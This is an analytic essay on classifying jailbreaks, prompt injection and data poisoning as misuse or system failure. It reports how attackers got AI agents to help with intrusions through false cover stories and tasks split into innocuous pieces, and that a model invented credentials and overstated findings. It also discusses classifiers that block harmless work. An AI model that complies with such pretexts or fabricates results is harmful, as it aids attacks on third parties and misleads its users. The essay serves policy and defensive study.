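# Jailbreaks, Prompt Injection and Data Poisoning: Misuse by the Attacker or Failure of the AI System?

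## Three kinds of attack and two labels

Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning are ways to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system do what an attacker wants. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection uses instructions that make a system depart from what its operator or user wants, and data poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from. When harm follows, the event can be recorded as misuse by the attacker or as failure of the AI system. Incident databases, reporting laws and courts have to choose one label or allow both, and the choice can determine who must notify the authorities and who must repair the system.

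Most of the systems discussed here contain a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Some are agents, which also use tools such as a browser or an email account to act on a person's behalf. The provider, called the developer in US law, is the organisation that develops a system or model and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it under its own authority, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or using a separate program, called a classifier, to block them.

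### The attacks

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls. With query access, the attacker can type into the system. With resource control, the attacker can alter a document or web page that the system will later read. With training data control, the attacker can insert or change the examples a model learns from, and with model control, the attacker can change the model's internal parameters.

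Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user. The attacker usually needs only query access. For example, a pupil might coax the answer out of a tutoring chatbot that should give only hints.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the main user. It exploits the way an application joins the user's text to a system prompt, the instructions the application's designer wrote in advance. A customer might type something that makes a furniture shop's assistant drop its sales role and write limericks. Roughly, "jailbreak" refers to the attacker's aim and "prompt injection" to the method, so the terms overlap when a user jailbreaks a model by overriding its system prompt.

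In indirect prompt injection, the attacker relies on resource control and does not have to interact with the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV so that a recruiter's AI tool approves them for interview.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. A prankster who fills a photo site with pictures of cats labelled as dogs may cause a model trained on that site to call cats dogs. Developers gather training text from many internet sources, which gives attackers many places to insert material. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning a relatively small portion of the data can be enough. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until a particular word or pattern appears and then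 does what the attacker chose.

People use "poisoning" more loosely for agents, extending it to tampering with the web pages or documents an agent consults. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this tampering takes effect while the agent is working and does not alter its training. The NIST taxonomy classes it as indirect prompt injection.

### Why language models are open to attack

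Engineers have dealt with the underlying weakness before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone into the handset. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a 1980s signalling standard solved this by sending commands along a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a command in the database language SQL. Parameterised queries prevent this by setting the structure of the command before the user's text arrives.

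A language model receives the designer's instructions, the user's request and any document the system opens as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty of separating instructions from data to ordinary language, which, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Developers can put markers around untrusted text or label it as data, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these measures create no hard security boundary.

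*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and enforce no separation between them. Such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from. Untrusted text also affects the model's behaviour through attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence one another. And because the same instruction can be phrased in endless ways, no finite amount of training can guarantee that the model will treat them all alike. The proof does not rule out prevention in a different architecture, or measures that make attacks rarer or less damaging. David C had already argued in December 2025 that language models are "inherently confusable" and may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

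Jailbreaks and data poisoning also exploit the fact that developers do not write out a model's behaviour as rules. Training on vast amounts of text gives a model many abilities, some of them unwelcome, and developers then use further training to discourage harmful responses. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company collects examples of forbidden requests and adjusts the model until it is less likely to comply with them. The unwelcome abilities can survive this training, so someone attempting a jailbreak looks for requests that the safety examples did not cover but that the model can still interpret. Data poisoning works because a model learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker who supplies some of the data can shape some of the behaviour. A buyer cannot easily check for this, since a flaw in a model's parameters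 is much harder to find than one in a program's source code.

### Who attacks and who is harmed

The attacker may be the user, an outsider or a supplier of data. The table shows the usual arrangement for each attack, though real cases do not always follow it.

| Attack | Who the attacker is | Whose system is turned | Who is harmed | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The provider's model, or a deployer's product built on it | Mostly third parties, such as the target of a fraud | The provider, through training and classifiers; the deployer, through filters and account checks |
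| Direct prompt injection | The user | The deployer's application | The deployer, or people whose data the application holds | The deployer, through design and permissions; the provider, through training |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who controls something the system reads | The assistant or agent that the user relies on | Often the user | The provider and the deployer; the user can only limit what the assistant may reach |
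| Data poisoning | A supplier of data, or anyone able to edit a source | The model trained on that data, and products built on it | Users of the model and people affected by its output | Whoever trains the model, usually the provider |

Indirect prompt injection fits the ordinary idea of misuse least well, because the user has done nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in many cases the main user is the one harmed. For example, an assistant with access to a user's mailbox might open a stranger's message and then forward private mail to that stranger.

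Attackers cannot repair the system, and the people harmed usually cannot either, so repair falls to the provider and the deployer, who can make different changes. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A deployer can often apply this rule without changing the model, for example by withholding sensitive tools from an assistant that reads strangers' email. Changing what the model has learned is up to whoever trains it.

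### Misuse, malfunction and robustness failure

The two labels follow a common division of AI risks. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international report separates malicious use, where someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm, from malfunctions, where systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters. Another group covers systemic risks, such as those to the labour market. The examples in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, an Australian government summary, each fit one label: a cyberattack carried out with AI's help is malicious use, and a system that gives out misleading information has malfunctioned. But an attack on the AI system itself can fit both.

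Misuse occurs when a person uses a system for a harmful end, against its intended purpose. A malfunction occurs when a system does not perform as intended or as its provider has stated. A robustness failure is a malfunction that occurs when the system receives hostile or unusual input.

Each definition fits some cases poorly. Someone who plants text on a web page has not "used" the assistant that later reads it, at least in the everyday sense. Qi and colleagues also mention casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and whose harmful purpose is hard to identify. The definition of malfunction is awkward when a provider openly warns of prompt injection. The provider has not misstated anything, but an assistant that mails a user's files to a stranger is still not performing as intended.

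NIST's taxonomy lists four goals that an attacker of generative AI may have, and they do not correspond neatly to the two labels. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's access to the system, and a privacy compromise exposes restricted information. In an integrity violation, the system is "forced to misperform against its intended objectives", which describes both an attack and a malfunction. The fourth goal, misuse enablement, is to circumvent technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, and NIST places jailbreaks here. Qi and colleagues instead classify jailbreaks under system integrity, reasoning that the guardrail is part of the system and the attack has broken it. Their classification leans towards failure because it focuses on what the system loses, whereas NIST's focus on what the attacker gains leans towards misuse.

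### Two traditions of reporting

Part of the disagreement is inherited from safety work, which tries to protect people from the system, and security work, which tries to protect the system from attackers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal accidental corruption. But an opponent can alter the message and recompute the checksum, so the sender needs cryptography with a secret key to guard against deliberate changes.

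The AI safety and computer security communities formed around different concerns. From the mid-2000s, the field that became known as "AI safety" worked on keeping very powerful future systems beneficial and under control, and its later work on machine learning centred on accidents. Computer security already had its own institutions by then, including the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999 and catalogues vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Funding was divided in the same way. Qi and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while the US defence research agency DARPA paid for that research under another programme.

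Safety engineers usually try to minimise the expected loss, the average harm over inputs drawn from some fixed distribution, while security engineers try to minimise the maximum loss over every input an adversary could choose. A fault that ordinary use triggers once in a million times barely affects the average, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so every time. Qi and colleagues therefore argue for judging safeguards separately on accidents and on attacks, since a safeguard that a determined attacker can beat may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm.

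These habits carried over into incident reporting. Safety reporting usually starts from a harm and works back to a fault in the model, such as a biased or invented answer. Conventional security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, assumes a malicious actor, a vulnerability and a victim who operates the system. It therefore needs more information about the attacker. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, asked twelve industry experts what a report should contain, and half wanted a record of malicious intent. The resulting scheme also has fields for the root cause and existing security measures, so a reporter can describe the attack and the weakness on one form. The scheme does not cover offensive AI, the use of AI to carry out attacks.

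That exclusion makes sense for a security team, but a jailbreak can involve both an attack on the AI system, when someone breaks a model's guardrail, and an attack with it, when they then use the model against a third party. The security pattern assumes that the victim is the operator, and safety reporting tends to expect an accident, but here the victim is a third party and the harm is deliberate.

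### Three answers and four questions

When an attack of this kind leads to harm, people give three answers about whose failure it was.

The first label is misuse by the attacker. Someone chose to do harm and deliberately got around the developer's safeguards. Qi and colleagues note that industry has no settled best practice against such attacks, so it is hard to name the standard that the developer fell short of.

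Another answer is that the event is the developer's failure, because the system's safeguards should have held against hostile input and did not. Companies can foresee that people will attack their products, and only the companies can change how those products behave.

The last answer is that the incident is both misuse and system failure, because the harm required a deliberate attack and a weakness in the system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat incidents as the product of a chain of causes. In their example of an agent that leaks a user's data, the causes include poor input screening in the system and a malicious web page in its surroundings, and different parties can correct each.

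Four questions help test these answers against actual cases: who caused the event, how it is recorded, who must report it, and who can fix it. The person who caused the event may not be the one who must report it or can fix it. With the doctored CV, the applicant caused the false result, but the recruiter or the maker of the screening tool would have to fix the tool. Whoever records the event might describe it as cheating by the applicant or as a defect in the software. Whether anyone must report it depends on the law, and often on how serious the harm was.

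The cause can be hard to identify even with good records. Pustozerova and colleagues list several possible sources of an agent's misbehaviour, including the person who set the task, the data the agent took in, a malicious tool and faulty communication between agents. Ezell and colleagues accept that some factors belong in more than one category, and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps to identify a remedy.

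## The Claude Code espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 the US company Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reported roughly 30 targets and "a handful" of confirmed intrusions. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said in a summary post on 13 November that it had high confidence that the group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state.

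The hackers had accounts and jailbroke Claude Code through the requests they sent it, without breaking into Anthropic. The people harmed were third parties.

### How the group used the model

The operators built a program that gave Claude tasks and tracked the results, and they connected it to security-testing tools, most of them open source. After a person entered a target, Claude surveyed its systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of which data to take.

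Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Anthropic first reported a peak speed of thousands of requests per second in its summary post, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing clients' defences. Their framework also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent individually, so the model never received the whole plan. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, so the operators had to check its results.

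Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations and the authorities, improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Misuse in the company's account, and the safeguards that failed

Anthropic consistently treats the event as misuse. Its report comes from its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse, and describes a "threat actor" who "manipulated" Claude. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took a similar view. In its letter asking Anthropic to testify, the committee credited the company's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the activity.

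Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous uses of its models, testified under oath on 17 December that nobody had compromised Claude's code or infiltrated Anthropic's labs. He said the group had "maliciously misused Claude" (official transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

In conventional computer security, that would be good evidence that the product had withstood the attack. It is weaker evidence for a language model, because a jailbreak manipulates the model's learned behaviour without changing the code. This attack still damaged the system's integrity under Qi and colleagues' classification.

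Anthropic's own report contains evidence that a safeguard failed. It describes Claude as "extensively trained to avoid harmful behaviors", yet the operators got the model's help by lying about who they were. Account monitoring eventually caught the group because the attack went on for so long, but the deception had let the operators "fly under the radar for long enough to launch their campaign". Graham also testified that the group had circumvented both safeguards and detection before Anthropic noticed it. The summary post calls the deception "jailbreaking", a word that does not appear in the full report.

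This was therefore a robustness failure in the refusal training. The monitoring is harder to judge because Anthropic did not say when the campaign began or how many requests Claude refused, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the company should have noticed. Anthropic later improved its classifiers, which shows that better ones were possible but not that the earlier ones were unreasonably weak.

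In the model's defence, honest security testers make the same requests every day, and Claude had no means of checking who its users worked for. A model in that position will either turn away some honest testers or help some liars. The missing safeguard may have been a check on the customer's identity, although that too would have been Anthropic's responsibility.

### The argument for calling it misuse

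The best reason to call the campaign misuse is that people decided its purpose. They chose the victims, lied to get the model's help and authorised each escalation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that humans built the framework, which was the hardest part. Recording only that "the model failed to refuse" would not explain why anyone attacked these 30 organisations.

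Terms of use also support the label. They set out what a provider offers and to whom, so a customer who breaks them is using the product against its intended purpose. The provider enforces them by banning the accounts.

The same abilities also serve defenders, which is Anthropic's stated reason for continuing to release such models. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from this case. The attackers also used network scanners and password crackers, and nobody would say that those tools had malfunctioned. But a password cracker does not come with a promise to refuse criminals. Anthropic says that it has built strong safeguards into Claude, and a safeguard offered as part of a product can fail.

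The label is also useful because it directs police and intelligence agencies towards the attacker. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Investigators need details like these, and a report about a product defect might well leave them out. Repairing Claude would not stop the group from trying again with another company's model.

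These are good reasons to record the misuse, but they don't justify leaving out the failure. The authorities can pursue an attacker while the provider repairs its safeguards, and Anthropic both shared intelligence and changed its classifiers.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

One way to test whether "misuse" is the right label for the campaign is to ask what the group would have done if Claude had refused. If it would have caused the same damage without Claude, the failed safeguard matters much less.

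Several critics doubted that the model had added much. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often humans had to step in. Klein conceded to CyberScoop that the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic", but he estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

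A state-backed group can presumably find ten people, and it could probably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude. But it might not have been able to target 30 of them with so little labour. The safeguard's failure therefore probably mattered more to the scale of the campaign than to any one intrusion. The public evidence does not show whether a human team would also have succeeded in the handful of break-ins that worked.

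That evidence comes almost entirely from the company whose safeguard is in question. Beaumont complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, the traces (such as an attacker's network addresses) that help others recognise an attack. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with firms and research labs. The company has since become more open, and its next major threat report, in September 2026, included indicators for several campaigns. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, found that security experts had largely applauded it, but noted that it gave no overall figures for the scale of misuse.

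The attackers might also have turned to another model. Anthropic could see only how people used Claude, but thought the case probably reflected behaviour across the most advanced models. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees at the December hearing, argued that attackers would find other ways to get the technology even if US companies put safeguards in place. Researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT in a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack.

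Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd because a Chinese state group has private models at its disposal and a large US company is more likely to detect its activity. She suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. If so, they might have turned to another prominent US model if Claude had refused. This is speculation, and Anthropic's evidence does not settle the hackers' motive.

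Later events give some support to the idea that attackers can find substitutes. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download a public framework that does much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself.

But a framework still needs a capable model, and attackers do not treat all models as equal. The September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed. This effort suggests that the criminal did not think just any model would do.

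Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable and Mythos models, and pointed to safeguards that greatly reduce harmful cyber abilities. The misuse it did find was on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stronger safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have moved to models with weaker ones. Any misuse that Anthropic missed would not appear in these findings.

If the attackers could easily have switched to another company's model, repairing Claude alone might prevent little harm, but the ease of switching would not show that Claude's safeguard had worked. If each provider could excuse a failure by pointing to its competitors, none could be faulted for a weakness they all shared.

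### The theft of Mexican government data

A case that began in December 2025 makes the failure easier to see. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found that an unknown hacker had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records (Claims Journal, 2026). The hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. In a later technical report, Gambit attributed the campaign to a small group and counted nine agencies as victims, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity.

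Some of the reported victims dispute this. Mexico's national electoral institute said it had identified no breaches in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems.

As in the 2025 campaign, the hacker used a cover story, claiming that the work was for a bug bounty, a reward for finding security flaws. This time Claude objected that instructions to hide the activity did not fit with legitimate testing. The hacker changed approach and, according to Gambit, got past the guardrails in 40 minutes. Claude then carried out thousands of commands, although it still refused some requests.

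GTG-1002 hid its purpose from the model. In the Mexican case, the warning signs were in the conversation and Claude had already identified them, so it is much harder to argue that the model could not have recognized the misuse. The hacker acted as deliberately as GTG-1002, but the evidence of a robustness failure is stronger.

Anthropic also described this attack a little differently. In its full report on the 2025 campaign, it had stressed deception by a well-resourced state group. This time, a representative told the press that the hacker had kept probing Claude until able to "jailbreak" it, which comes closer to saying that the safeguard failed under repeated attempts. As before, the company banned the accounts and used the examples to improve its models. The representative added that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt misuse. Anthropic still blamed the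 attacker but accepted that the repair was its own job. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, likewise mentions both the hackers' actions and the bypassed guardrails.

OpenAI told Claims Journal that the hacker had tried to use its models in ways that broke its policies, and that its tools had refused. This is hard to reconcile with Gambit's technical report, published about six weeks later. According to Live Science, the attackers used an OpenAI model to produce 2,597 reports on data stolen from 305 internal servers. OpenAI may have been referring to other requests, since a request to summarise a document can look harmless when the system has no information about where the document came from.

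Claude's contribution is clearest in the attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area. The industrial security company Dragos found in *AI in the Breach* that the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. Claude recognised, without being told, that one server might lead to these systems, and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems. Most of the techniques were already public, but Claude cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours.

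A firm refusal would probably have made more difference here than in 2025, because this attacker seems to have relied on Claude for knowledge as well as labour. It might still not have prevented every theft. Gambit found evidence that the attack exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities, and Dragos warned that organisations without basic security controls are at greater risk from AI-assisted attacks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could fix those weaknesses, because they were in the victims' networks.

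## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models because of a jailbreak, although nobody had reported a victim. Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak and had no plan to attack anyone, so there was no misuse to record. The only possible failure was in a safeguard, and the parties disagreed about whether it had failed.

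### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing the model's most dangerous abilities.

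Within days, the Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly met soon afterwards with White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and President Donald Trump approved restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

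On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, from Tom's Hardware, noted that the ban also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the directive the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

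On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested it. The government also wanted cooperation on future models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a letter of 26 June in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work on protocols and standards for security assessments. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards,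 and to notify them of significant jailbreaks. These promises are voluntary and separate from the reporting duties in state law.

CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had suspended a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable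 access.

The worry is easy to understand, because Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 and only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. An official who learned that researchers had got past the safeguards within days could not know whether the next person would extract a trivial bug or a serious one.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had given nobody anything new. It first said that the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

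This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique was. The researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so their test cannot show whether the technique would also uncover flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no such abilities, but outsiders have mostly had to rely on its statement.

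Anthropic asked an outsider, Katie Moussouris, to review the Amazon paper. She founded the security company Luta Security and is a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that Fable 5 refused an open request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as routine maintenance. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris regarded this as the find, fix and test cycle that defenders go through every day. Willison (2026) quotes an interview with The Atlantic in which she called it "the model working as intended" and said that Anthropic was not paying her.

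In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered defensive work such as disclosing vulnerabilities. Moussouris spent years on the US expert group that renegotiated the wording. She thought the Fable 5 order repeated the mistake because attackers could turn to foreign models that the United States cannot control. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

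A tester checks a repair by running the attack against it and seeing whether the attack fails, so the same script can be a defender's test and an attacker's exploit. This is partly why Moussouris could honestly call the output defensive while officials called it dangerous.

Her description still leaves Anthropic to explain why Fable 5 refused a task in one wording and accepted much the same task in another. Either the model was wrong to refuse harmless work or it was wrong to do dangerous work. Anthropic says it had meant the model to refuse some harmless work.

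### The safety margin and the cost of the fix

Cybersecurity requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and Anthropic's classifiers block those past a certain point. Classifiers make mistakes near that point, so Anthropic sets it some way into the harmless end of the range. The company uses the term "safety margin" for the requests that are probably innocent but get blocked anyway. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

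The margin also gives Anthropic a way to classify jailbreaks by how far they get:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer from within the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous request just beyond it, without reaching the core behaviour that the classifier exists to block.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak produces some specific harmful behaviour but little else.
- A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour.

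Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in the minor group. For the vulnerability finding, this fits the company's own rules. In its detailed list of what the classifiers should block, Anthropic says that low-risk work includes finding flaws that other models can already find, and that it blocks much of this low-risk work only as a precaution. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because the same list puts exploit development in a high-risk group that the company expects to block, and Anthropic explicitly says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A weaker model could have written the code, but by Anthropic's own description, this safeguard should probably have stopped it.

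The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The fix also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. She was too pessimistic about blocking the particular technique, but right that the attempt would make the model worse. Anthropic lists debugging and repairing simple flaws as benign uses, which the classifiers are not supposed to block, so each of these refusals is also a small malfunction.

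Anthropic can narrow a classifier's safety margin as it learns more. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company adjusted a separate classifier so that it blocks far fewer harmless biology questions than it did at launch. The disadvantages of a wide margin may therefore be at least partly temporary.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no common measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), it was meant to assess a jailbreak's outcome and impact, not just whether one exists.

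Anthropic's draft, published in early July, sets out four criteria for scoring a jailbreak. The table shows how an assessor might apply them if a security firm found a way to make an imaginary model write working attacks on websites.

| Criterion | What it measures | The invented case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The attacks match an expert's work, and no other tool can produce them | 4, the maximum |
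| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the technique works on | It works on several types of flaw, but only in websites | Middling |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try | High |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | The firm needed months of specialist work and told only the provider | 0 |

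The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if the provider cannot fix the weakness quickly, but may not lower it.

The score can change while the model stays the same. If someone posted the firm's technique online, discoverability would rise to its maximum and the total would go up. If free tools could write the same attacks a year later, capability gain would fall to zero, which would end the scoring and make the jailbreak CJS-0 however easy or well known it was. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score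 zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique would presumably also be CJS-0. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which had just lost its newest models for more than two weeks, and the first criterion closely follows the argument the company had made in its defence. The criterion is still sensible, because a government deciding whether to take a model away from hundreds of millions of people needs to know how much danger the jailbreak adds.

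But a safeguard that is bypassed has failed, even if the jailbreak adds no danger. The baseline also includes other companies' models, so whenever one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less severe on this scale.

CNAS proposed its own four criteria a few days before Anthropic's. Three overlap with Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the content it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in a longer conversation or a long agentic task. That would matter in a case like the 2025 espionage campaign, where the model worked for hours at a time. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry, so that the provider would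 not be assessing its own model. The response would depend on the severity, from a simple patch to identity checks or, at the extreme, the loss of public access.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Forum's system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, all of which Anthropic's draft also covered, but it has an industry body behind it. The Forum's six members include OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named as partners in its draft. The Forum's director described the members' joint work to Congress (Frontier Model Forum, *The AI Security Landscape*).

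Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about jailbreaks. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks and data poisoning as examples of "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws". This wording is closer to describing a system failure than the language of misuse that Anthropic used about the 2025 espionage campaign. It suits a case like Fable 5, where there was a weakness to share but no attacker.

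### The argument that no model is fully resistant

Anthropic's broadest objection to the suspension was that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so a government that recalled models for narrow jailbreaks would have to recall all of them and would stop almost every new release.

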